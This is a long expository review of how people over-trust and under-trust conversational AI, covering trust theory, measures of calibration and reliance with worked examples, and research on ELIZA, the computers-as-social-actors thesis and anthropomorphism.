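# Over-trust and under-trust in conversational AI: what happens when people judge machines as they judge people

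## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

A person over-trusts a system that gives information or advice when they trust it more than its reliability on the task warrants, and under-trusts it when they trust it less than that. Engineers studied both errors among pilots and plant operators long before chatbots were common. Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT raise the problem in a new way because they talk, and people have a lifetime of practice in judging others by how they talk.

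Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot replies with four well-written paragraphs, which open with sympathy for his sore back and end by assuring him that the combination is harmless. He takes the ibuprofen, unaware that it can make such tablets less effective and, with some of them, damage the kidneys. His sister enters the same two drugs into a pharmacy's interaction checker, which correctly shows a red code and the words "avoid combination". She thinks the checker is crude and assumes it flags everything, so she ignores the warning.

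That pair is invented, but there are real examples from older automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the engineering research, describes pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty likewise failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of their potential benefit.

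Developers of conversational AI start with a language model, a neural network they train to continue text by computing how probable each possible next word is. People then compare alternative replies, and the developers adjust the network towards the kind that people prefer. Many systems are also trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Then the developers give the model a persona (a name, a manner, usually the word "I") and an interface, most often a chat window. The resulting system writes attentive prose on almost any subject, and writes just as smoothly when its answer is wrong.

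An autopilot does a bounded job, and its operators can measure its performance fairly easily, whereas a chatbot's work is open-ended. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, add that a chatbot with memory changes as it accumulates exchanges with its user, so the user at interaction 500 faces a different system from the one they assessed at interaction 10.

### The grounds of trust in people

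The most widely used definition of trust comes from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. A person can trust in this sense without yet taking a risk, because the risk arises only when they act. Trust also requires more than predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction, but this makes them unwilling to be vulnerable to him by bringing it.

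Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three perceived qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within some domain, so a firm may trust an analyst with its figures but not with its most important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster in particular, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles the truster finds acceptable. They give the example of an employee wondering whether to confess his mistakes to a possible mentor. A brilliant, principled manager with no attachment to him might use the confession to help the company at his expense. A kind manager who does not know how the firm works might repeat it to the wrong person and wreck his career. Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when the truster has only reputation to go by, and that benevolence matters more as the relationship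 grows.

Lee and See adapt the scheme to machines. They replace ability with performance (what the system does), integrity with process (how its algorithms work), and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose is an awkward match for benevolence, because automation has no intentions and can only embody those of its designers. But they note that people may attribute motives to a machine as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. Trust in machines can also develop in an unusual order. In one experiment they describe, operators who had read a description of the system's purpose began with something like faith in it and judged its dependability only later.

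*Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995) draws a second distinction, separate from these qualities. It is between competence-based trust, which rests on good reasons such as a colleague's record of careful work, and care-based trust, which grows out of mutual care. McAllister surveyed 194 managers and professionals about particular colleagues. Items for competence-based trust asked, for instance, whether the colleague's record gave any reason to doubt their preparation for the job. Items for care-based trust asked whether the respondent could bring the colleague a problem and expect a caring response. McAllister expected care-based trust to need some competence-based trust to develop, but to be able to last without it once mature, because people who have concluded that a colleague cares about them explain away that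 colleague's lapses. The idea that mature care-based trust can last on its own came from research on close relationships. His survey could not show this happening because it measured each pair of colleagues at only one time.

According to Psych Safety's entry on *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust*, a 2023 critical review and meta-analysis by Legood and colleagues advised researchers to stop using his scales because they do not separate the two bases of trust well enough. The distinction remains useful for chatbots, since a user may take medical advice from a system for its apparent knowledge or for its apparent concern. Which of the two matters more for taking advice is an open question. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) compared people's decisions before and after a conversation with an AI and found that, of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance.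 The effect was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, p = 0.04) and comes from a single experiment.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of accepting, checking or rejecting a system's output. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. An operator who trusts a controller may have no time to engage it, and one who doubts it may use it anyway because they are too busy to do the job by hand.

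Studies have found gaps between trust and reliance in both directions. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a cross-cultural study whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either. Lee and See cite a study in which people said they preferred automated aids but underused them more than human aids. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points to an experiment in which the task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI but not how much they trusted it. People who infer trust from use, or use from trust, will therefore often be mistaken. The inference is especially tempting with chat logs, which, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes, record what users type next but show little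 of their beliefs or later decisions.

Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust on a given task, whatever its users feel. Everett and colleagues stress that people can perceive a system as more or less trustworthy than it is. They write that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but "cannot program trust", because trust is an impression that people form.

In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that factory operators learn a machine's limits through training, set procedures and long observation of its performance, while chatbot users mostly rely on fluent text, signs of empathy, prompt and consistent replies, and ease of use. These cues have little to do with the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which include technical robustness, transparency and accountability. Meeting the requirements might even reduce felt trust, since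 a company that publishes its chatbot's error rates weakens the illusion of competence. Gulati and Oliver suggest thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose goals come from the company that deploys it.

They present no new data, and they call for research to measure the gap between the trust people feel and the trust systems deserve. They also fail to count some real evidence of performance. A user who keeps a tool because it has saved her time for months has learned something about how well it performs, even if she cannot say how it works. Still, one finding that Everett and colleagues report gives the argument some support. In a meta-analysis, performance predicted trust in every category of AI, but it was less predictive for chatbots and social robots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles.

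### Appropriate reliance, misuse and disuse

Lee and See plot trust against a system's capability. Trust is well calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Above the line is over-trust, and below it is what they call distrust, or under-trust. Neither more trust nor less is therefore better in itself. They also say trust should have resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce similarly large differences in trust, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and moments. For example, a chatbot may be excellent at summarizing a document but poor at recalling an obscure court case, so any single level of trust in the whole system will be wrong for at least one of those tasks.

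If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user believes exactly that, her confidence is well calibrated. But if she accepts every answer, she still accepts all the wrong ones. To do better, she needs discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance on a single answer as accepting it when it is incorrect, and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is correct.

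This is why general suspicion is a poor remedy. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* warns that lowering trust may lead people to avoid AI instead of making better decisions. A result in Lee and See's review also suggests that a trusting disposition need not stop people from paying attention. In a 1993 experiment on automation of constant reliability, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low caught 18.7%.

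In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the behavioural errors in terms that engineers still use. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly and make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance.

They write that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, often because designers ignored how rare the danger was. Manners play no part in this account. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in only 1% of normal checks, and a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks. In 100,000 checks it will give 99 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about ten alarms in eleven are false. An operator who ignores it has learned to do so from experience. The sister who dismissed the interaction checker may have done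 the same, if it had flagged her harmless prescriptions for years.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them see trust as a kind of reliance that involves something more and leaves the truster open to betrayal. An older version of the encyclopedia's entry describes the philosopher Annette Baier's test, which asks what feelings are appropriate when things go wrong. A man who sets his watch by his neighbour's morning walk can only feel disappointed if she stays in bed, but he could feel betrayed if she had promised to wake him. By that test, a chatbot that gives a wrong answer can disappoint its user but not betray them. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) makes a similar argument from sociology. It argues that dealings with robots lack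 reciprocity, the possibility of betrayal and the standing to make claims on the other party, so researchers who believe they are studying trust may be committing a "category error".

The dispute affects how safety cases can be argued. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) ties honesty to trust, as distinct from mere reliance, and concludes that a safety case cannot assume in one part that a system has no agency and in another that it is honest. It also notes that the philosophers Simion and Kelp (2023) proposed a way to avoid this conflict. They treat trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that an artefact's functions bring norms which it is in a sense obliged to follow. Everyday speech uses the word even more loosely, and Viehoff (2023) remarks that people readily talk of trusting Google Maps, a vacuum robot or a phone battery.

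Everett and colleagues reply from psychology that even if AI cannot take part in a relationship of trust, much evidence suggests that people treat it as though it could. They cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". This is weak evidence of social trust, since it would be just as natural to say that one trusts a phone battery, Viehoff's example. Mayer and colleagues' definition gives a better reason for keeping the word, because it covers any party that the truster *perceives* to act with volition. A user who perceives a chatbot that way and makes himself vulnerable to what it does meets the definition, whether or not the chatbot has volition.

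However, people do not always treat human and machine partners alike. Lee and See describe a simulated pasteurisation plant where operators could hand over control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. How trustworthy the operators thought they seemed to others affected their decision to hand over control only when they believed the partner was a person. When they believed it was a machine, their decision followed their trust in the partner more closely.

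### One explanation for both errors

The brother's and sister's mistakes might have the same cause. People judge one another by interpersonal trust heuristics, quick rules such as "fluent and confident means knowledgeable", and according to the thesis that computers are social actors (CASA), they automatically apply social rules to machines too. These rules work tolerably well between people because it is hard to talk well about drug interactions without having learned something about them. But a chatbot can sound knowledgeable whether or not its answer is right, so the rules lead people to over-trust it and to under-trust a reliable checker that gives terse answers. If this is correct, making a system sound more or less knowledgeable should raise or lower people's trust in it, even when its accuracy stays the same.

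False alarms offer a rival explanation for under-trust, and an ethnographic study challenges the framework itself. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found patterns of use that the usual theories of trust in machines did not explain. People's use of conversational AI followed their sense of what it enabled them to do, and their trust in themselves seemed to matter more than their trust in the system.

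## How over-trust and under-trust are measured

If people rate a chatbot as more trustworthy when it sounds friendly, they may be starting to over-trust it, or they may have trusted it too little before. To find out which, researchers have to compare trust with how often the system is right. They measure trust mainly by giving users questionnaires about the system, asking them how confident they are that a particular answer is right, and observing what they do, such as whether they switch to the system's advice.

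### Questionnaires, confidence and behaviour

Trust questionnaires ask people how far they agree with statements about a system, usually after they have used it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four such statements, each rated on a seven-point scale, in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. One was about whether the AI gave reliable support, and another about whether it kept the participant's best interests in mind. Mayer and colleagues call these ability and benevolence, and an average of the four ratings cannot show which of them a participant was thinking of.

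People use the word "trust" especially loosely when they talk about conversational systems. In *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research*, Edwards and Sanoubari (2019) point out that some users distrust a voice assistant because they doubt its competence, while others worry about what happens to their data. They also note that the field lacked robust, validated measures. A high trust score is also hard to interpret, because it may come from a good system or from a credulous user. In *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration*, Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva (2022) describe an implicit assumption among designers that more trust is always the goal, and a questionnaire alone gives designers no reason to question it.

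Stated confidence is easier to interpret. The researcher shows a participant an answer and asks how likely it is to be right, from 0% to 100%. Accuracy uses the same scale, so the two are directly comparable.

For behaviour, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two simple measures:

Agreement fraction = decisions that match the system's ÷ all decisions

Switch fraction = decisions the user changed to match the system's ÷ decisions on which they first disagreed

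How often users switch to a system's advice is better evidence of reliance than how often they agree with it, because a user can agree by coincidence. But neither fraction accounts for whether the advice was right.

Trust questionnaires and people's decisions about whether to follow advice can give different results, partly because people sometimes accept advice despite reservations about the system, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes. Questionnaires also measure trust in the system as a whole, while a decision concerns one answer, so someone who generally trusts an adviser may still think a particular answer is wrong.

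In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on the AI followed its recommendations more often, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following advice (a correlation of 0.425). The scores were more weakly related to how often people used the AI's explanations (a correlation of 0.26). Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to score lower.

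### Measures of stated confidence

Two measures, both of which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) use in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, separate calibration from discrimination. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the typical gap between how confident people are and how often the system is right. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, for example 70–80% and 80–90%. In each bin they take the difference between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, ignoring its sign. They then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

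ECE = Σₘ (nₘ ÷ N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and confₘ and accₘ are the bin's average confidence and accuracy. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. Take every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer, and count how often the user was more confident in the right one:

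AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got higher confidence + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

A user who guesses scores about 0.5, and one who always gives right answers more confidence than wrong ones scores 1.

A user can score well on calibration error and badly on AUC, or the reverse. Suppose a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. One user puts the chance that each answer is right at 80%. Her calibration error is zero, but her AUC is only 0.5 because she gives right and wrong answers the same rating. Another user says 60% for each right answer and 50% for each wrong one. His AUC is a perfect 1, but his calibration error is 0.42 because the answers he rated at 60% were all right and those he rated at 50% were all wrong.

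Calibration error also doesn't show whether people over-trust or under-trust a system. The second user has too little confidence in the right answers and too much in the wrong ones, and the formula adds both gaps together. His average confidence is 58% and the system's accuracy is 80%, so he under-trusts it by 22 percentage points overall. To show which way its participants erred, a study needs to report that signed difference or a chart of confidence against accuracy.

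### Measures of accepting and rejecting answers

When users accept or reject answers, researchers can count each kind of mistake:

Over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

Under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose the same invented system has three interfaces. With interface A, users accept 76 of its right answers and 16 of its wrong ones. With B, they accept 56 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and with C, 72 and 6. If we count a decision as correct when the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, the results are as follows.

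| | Interface A | Interface B | Interface C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 68 | 86 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.81 |
| Threshold (c) | −1.24 | −0.14 | −0.38 |

B halves the over-reliance rate, but its users make 12 fewer correct decisions than A's users because they also reject 24 right answers, 20 more than A's users do. Users of A do no better than someone who accepts every answer without reading it, who would also make 80 correct decisions. Only C's users are more accurate than the system itself.

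The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to taking advice. The idea is that each answer gives the user some impression of being sound, and the user accepts it if that impression is strong enough. Right answers tend to make a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in units of their spread. The threshold, written c, is how strong an impression the user demands before accepting, relative to the midpoint between those averages. With H for the share of right answers accepted and F for the share of wrong answers accepted, the formulas are:

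d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. For interface A, H is 95% and F is 80%, so d′ is 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. The value of c is negative when the user is inclined to accept and positive when they are inclined to reject.

The calculation shows that A and B differ almost entirely in their thresholds. B's users are more cautious about right and wrong answers alike, but no better at telling them apart. A blanket warning might have this effect. C's users have more than twice the sensitivity, which might happen if the interface showed them evidence of whether an answer is right.

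A stricter threshold can still be worth having. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. In the invented example, moving from A to B prevents 8 wrong acceptances but adds 20 wrong rejections. B is the better interface if accepting a wrong answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This could easily be true of drug interactions, though probably not of film recommendations. C is better than B whatever the stakes, because its users make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

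The formulas don't work when users accept all or none of the answers of one kind, because z is then infinite. This often happens in short tests with few errors to catch. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

Separating the threshold from discrimination matters because appropriate reliance can rise without clear evidence that people are judging advice better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

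Berger and colleagues reanalysed 10 datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those averages give a sensitivity of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a threshold of about +0.63, which means they were reluctant to change their minds. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people would have done better by accepting more of its advice. Nearly all these systems gave only a classification, without a chatbot's fluent language, so people may not show the same reluctance in conversation. Still, the results suggest that over-reliance is not always the main problem.

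### Two measures of appropriate reliance

The simple rates cannot show whether the system changed anyone's mind. If a user already believes a false claim and a chatbot makes the same claim, she counts as over-relying if she keeps her belief, although she might have made the same mistake alone. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the simple rates, and another ten used a measure that Schemmer and colleagues designed to solve this problem.

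That measure requires participants to answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. It has two parts:

Relative AI reliance = times the user started wrong, got right advice and adopted it ÷ times the user started wrong and got right advice

Relative self-reliance = times the user started right, got wrong advice and resisted it ÷ times the user started right and got wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues tested this measure on 200 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had most influenced it. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance changed little, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Trust ratings were almost the same, at 4.45 without explanations and 4.4 with them, so a questionnaire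 alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

People without explanations resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that they could recognise it. But these people switched to right advice only slightly more often than to wrong advice (29.6% against 28.1% of the time). Comparing the two rates shows that they resisted wrong advice mainly because they resisted most advice. Explanations widened the difference, to 38.9% against 30.5%, which suggests a modest improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong.

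The measure drops cases where the user and the system agree from the start, so it misses those in which a chatbot confirms a mistake the user has already made, perhaps making her surer of it. Having people answer alone first also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce over-reliance or anchor people to their first answer, and so may explain why participants took so little advice. It is also unlike much ordinary use of chatbots, since people often ask questions they can't answer themselves.

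In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection to judging reliance by outcomes. If an AI is much more likely than the user to be right, accepting its answer is sensible even if the answer turns out to be wrong, but the usual rates would count that as over-reliance. The paper instead defines reliance as how often a user goes with the AI when the two disagree, and compares this with the behaviour of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely each party is to be right.

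They then divide the user's shortfall into two losses. Let R be the ideal decision-maker's score, R₀ the score from always following either the AI or the human, whichever is better, and B the user's actual score. Let Rₘ be the best possible score for someone who accepts the AI's advice exactly as often as the user does but chooses the best occasions for it. Then:

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

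Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

For example, if R is 90, R₀ is 80, Rₘ is 88 and B is 82, the reliance loss is 0.2 and the discrimination loss is 0.6, so this user accepts advice at roughly the right rate but on the wrong occasions.

Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The AI's explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they had caused over-reliance. People did accept the AI's answers more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of their loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, so lowering their general trust would have gained them almost nothing.

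This approach also has limitations. It treats every decision as a choice between the human's answer and the AI's, so it does not cover someone who takes half of a chatbot's plan and rewrites the rest. Discrimination loss does not separate misjudging the AI from misjudging oneself. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when every question is different, because if the calculation fits the data too closely, the score will reflect knowledge that nobody could have had. Guo and colleagues' conclusions held when they used a more conservative estimate.

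### Comparing trust with accuracy

Measuring over-trust or under-trust requires comparing users' trust with the system's accuracy, not just recording whether trust rose or fell. Suppose a friendlier style raises users' average confidence in the system's answers from 60% to 75%. That brings their confidence closer to the system's accuracy if the system is right 80% of the time, but further from it if the system is right 50% of the time.

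*Explain To Decide* (2023) stresses that the user's own accuracy also matters for decisions. Schemmer and colleagues describe a case from earlier research in which automation is right 99% of the time and the human 50%. A person who cannot tell when the automation is wrong does best by accepting everything, which gives an over-reliance rate of 100%.

The choice of test answers can also distort the comparison. The AI in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of those participants saw, and did not tell participants how accurate it was. This gave the researchers enough errors to study, but a participant who trusted the AI as much as its normal performance warranted would have trusted it too much in the experiment.

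A study that shows people only wrong answers cannot detect under-trust, because participants have no right answers to reject. If a researcher tested the three invented interfaces on the 20 wrong answers alone, B would look much better than A and almost as good as C. She would not see the 24 right answers that B's users rejected.

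## Why people judge talking machines by rules learned on people

In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program that could keep up a typed conversation in English without understanding any of it. He compared the program to a foreigner with a good ear who knows very little English. If the foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days" and understands only "I am", he can still seem sympathetic by repeating the rest and asking how long the speaker has been "very unhappy these days".

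ELIZA worked in much the same way. It searched each sentence for keywords, picked the one Weizenbaum had ranked highest, and applied a rule attached to that word. One rule covered sentences that contained "you" followed later by "me". It kept only the words between them and built a question around those words, so "It seems that you hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you". When ELIZA found no keyword, it typed a stock remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

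Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because people accept a therapist who seems to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Speakers credit their partner with knowledge and insight to keep their sense of being understood, and Weizenbaum calls this "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". Some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum saw this as dangerous because people were starting to base important decisions on what computers printed. He had designed ELIZA to hide when it failed to understand, but he thought a useful successor would have to show it.

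The best-known story about ELIZA comes from Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, yet after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* quotes this passage and his later remark that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

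The secretary's request that Weizenbaum leave the room while she used ELIZA is weak evidence that she was deluded, since someone writing in a diary would also want her employer out of the room. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam later said that he had missed his secretary's need for an outlet for her feelings. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions they knew would confuse ELIZA, which suggests that they had seen through the illusion and were helping to keep it up. Researchers needed experiments to find out whether people respond socially to computers without meaning to.

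### The politeness experiment and its replication

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University repeated established social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. The results led them to the CASA ("computers are social actors") thesis. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argue that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", meaning that a familiar cue sets off a habit before the person considers how the situation differs from the usual one. According to Fabes and colleagues, participants applied gender stereotypes to computers and favoured those on their own team, while denying that computers warranted social treatment.

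The most famous of these experiments, published in 1994, was about politeness. A student will probably give a kinder answer about how a lesson went if the teacher asks than if a stranger does. Nass and his colleagues wanted to know whether people would be similarly kind to a computer that asked about its own performance.

A computer showed each participant 20 facts about American culture, for instance that 43% of American teenagers kiss on the first date. It then gave a 12-question test, told every participant that they had answered the same eight questions correctly, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Afterwards, participants rated the session on 21 adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair". Ten Stanford students gave their ratings on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in a different room, and ten on paper.

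The researchers had removed most of the cues that might make the computer seem human. It had no voice or face, and it called itself "this computer" rather than "I". Even so, participants who rated the computer on the machine itself gave it an average of 5.6, while those who rated it on a different computer gave it 4.5. The first group's ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign that people in that group were telling white lies.

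Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands but left out the paper questionnaire. Both groups' ratings averaged 5.7 and varied by about the same amount. The original difference was very large, roughly 1.6 standard deviations when calculated from the published statistics. The replication rules out a difference close to that size, but it could have missed one of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

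Heyselaar attributes the change to a loss of novelty. Students in the early 1990s used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was new. Today's students have grown up with computers that do such things. Her explanation contradicts Reeves and Nass, who held that the response was universal and that experience would not weaken it. She expects people to stop treating chatbots and robots as social actors too, perhaps within a generation.

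Her reading of earlier studies is less convincing. She suggests that researchers found the effect where the technology was new, as with a talking navigation system in 2005, and did not find it where it was familiar, as with a text chatbot in 2003. But a chatbot seems unlikely to have been more familiar in 2003 than a talking navigation system was in 2005.

Heyselaar cautions that she could not obtain the original model of computer and that she tested only politeness, one of many social responses that Nass and his colleagues reported. People today may assume that all computers share data, in which case her participants may have been polite to both machines. Both of her groups gave ratings close to those of the original polite group, which fits that possibility. However, Dutch students in 2022 may use a rating scale differently from Stanford students in the 1990s, so the match could be a coincidence.

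Even a successful replication of the politeness experiment would have told us little about trust, because a student can praise a teacher's lesson without believing it. CASA can explain over-trust only if people also apply social rules when deciding whether to believe a computer, and the experiment did not test that.

### Other explanations of the social response

Some researchers accept that people respond socially to machines but doubt that they only reuse habits learned from dealing with people. In 2020 Andrew Gambino, Jesse Fox and Rabindra Ratan proposed that people also develop scripts specifically for machines. For example, a regular user of a voice assistant may learn to speak in short commands and repeat herself without embarrassment, which she would be unlikely to do with a colleague. Her behaviour is still social in some ways, but she learned it from using machines. On this view,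 experience changes how people respond socially to machines but doesn't necessarily stop them from doing so.

In *On Seeing Human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo offered a broader theory of why people anthropomorphise some things more than others, and more at some times than at others. In their theory, this depends on how readily knowledge about people, which everyone has most of, comes to mind, how much someone wants to understand and predict what the thing will do, and how much they want company. The theory therefore predicts that people will see a chatbot as more human when it behaves unpredictably or when they are lonely, and as less human once they have a good idea of how it works.

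Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, thinks that knowing how a chatbot works will make much less difference. Her argument begins with evolution. Until recently, anything that could hold a fluent conversation was a living being that could go hungry, get hurt or die, so people could safely infer from the conversation alone that they were talking to such a being. Masks, puppets, recordings and books only partly separated speech from the speaker. There was a person behind each of them, and, unlike current language models, none could sustain a live conversation without one.

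Macrine then turns to a theory of perception in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing the signals it receives, giving great weight to expectations that have always held. When it encounters fluent, responsive talk, it guesses that the cause is a living speaker. Macrine argues that a user's knowledge that the chatbot has no mind does not reach the process that makes this guess, so the user can sincerely say that nobody is there and still feel, during the conversation, that somebody is. She also expects the feeling to grow stronger as systems become more fluent and responsive.

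The explanations differ most in what they predict about experience and knowledge:

| Explanation | When people respond to a machine as a person | With experience | On learning that it has no mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASA | Whenever it shows social cues | No change | No change |
| Novelty (Heyselaar) | While the technology is new | The response fades | No clear prediction |
| Separate scripts | Mostly before they have habits for machines | Habits for machines take over | Habits for machines come to mind |
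| Three-factor theory | When they are lonely, or cannot predict it | The response weakens as they understand it | The response weakens |
| Evolutionary mismatch (Macrine) | When it talks much as a living speaker would | No weakening | No change during conversation |

Macrine limits her argument to systems that reproduce the whole pattern of human conversation, and does not expect simple chatbots to have the full effect. Yet ELIZA, which used only a few keyword rules, is the classic example of people responding socially to a program they knew was a machine. If such simple rules were enough, people's willingness to fill in the gaps may matter more than how closely a system imitates a human speaker.

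Over-trust does not require an evolved expectation either. People could learn during their own lives to link fluency with knowledge, and then apply this to chatbots. A learned association should weaken as people encounter fluent mistakes, whereas Macrine expects an evolved one to persist. And even if everyone automatically infers a speaker, that doesn't explain why they believe what the speaker says, since our ancestors also had to deal with living speakers who were dishonest or foolish. Macrine herself distinguishes recognizing what kind of thing a system is from matching trust to what it can do.

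### Evidence on knowledge and experience

Macrine lists results that would count against her account. One is that changing people's beliefs about AI makes them attribute fewer mental states to a chatbot during a fluent conversation. She proposes a test in which everyone confirms that they are using a language model without understanding or inner life. Half get plain text, and the other half get the same model with a synthetic voice and the word "I". She expects both groups to give similar answers when asked whether the system has a mind, but the second group to disclose more personal information, excuse more errors and follow more advice. If people's behaviour followed their stated beliefs instead, that would also count against her account.

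Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, compared how people read the same words when they believed a human or an AI had written them. Participants read short exchanges in Chinese. In one, a person says she ate fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" The researchers told 30 participants that a human had written the replies and the other 29 that an AI companion had. Irony is useful here because readers have to decide whether the writer meant something other than the literal words or made a mistake.

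Participants who thought a human was responding read about 70% of the ironic replies as irony and 15% as misunderstandings. For replies they thought came from an AI, the figures were about 55% and 39%. People therefore interpreted identical sentences differently depending on who they believed had written them. But they still took most of the AI's ironic replies as deliberate, which means they still treated it as something that can have intentions. Rao and colleagues call this a partial intentional stance. To take the intentional stance is to explain behaviour by beliefs and aims.

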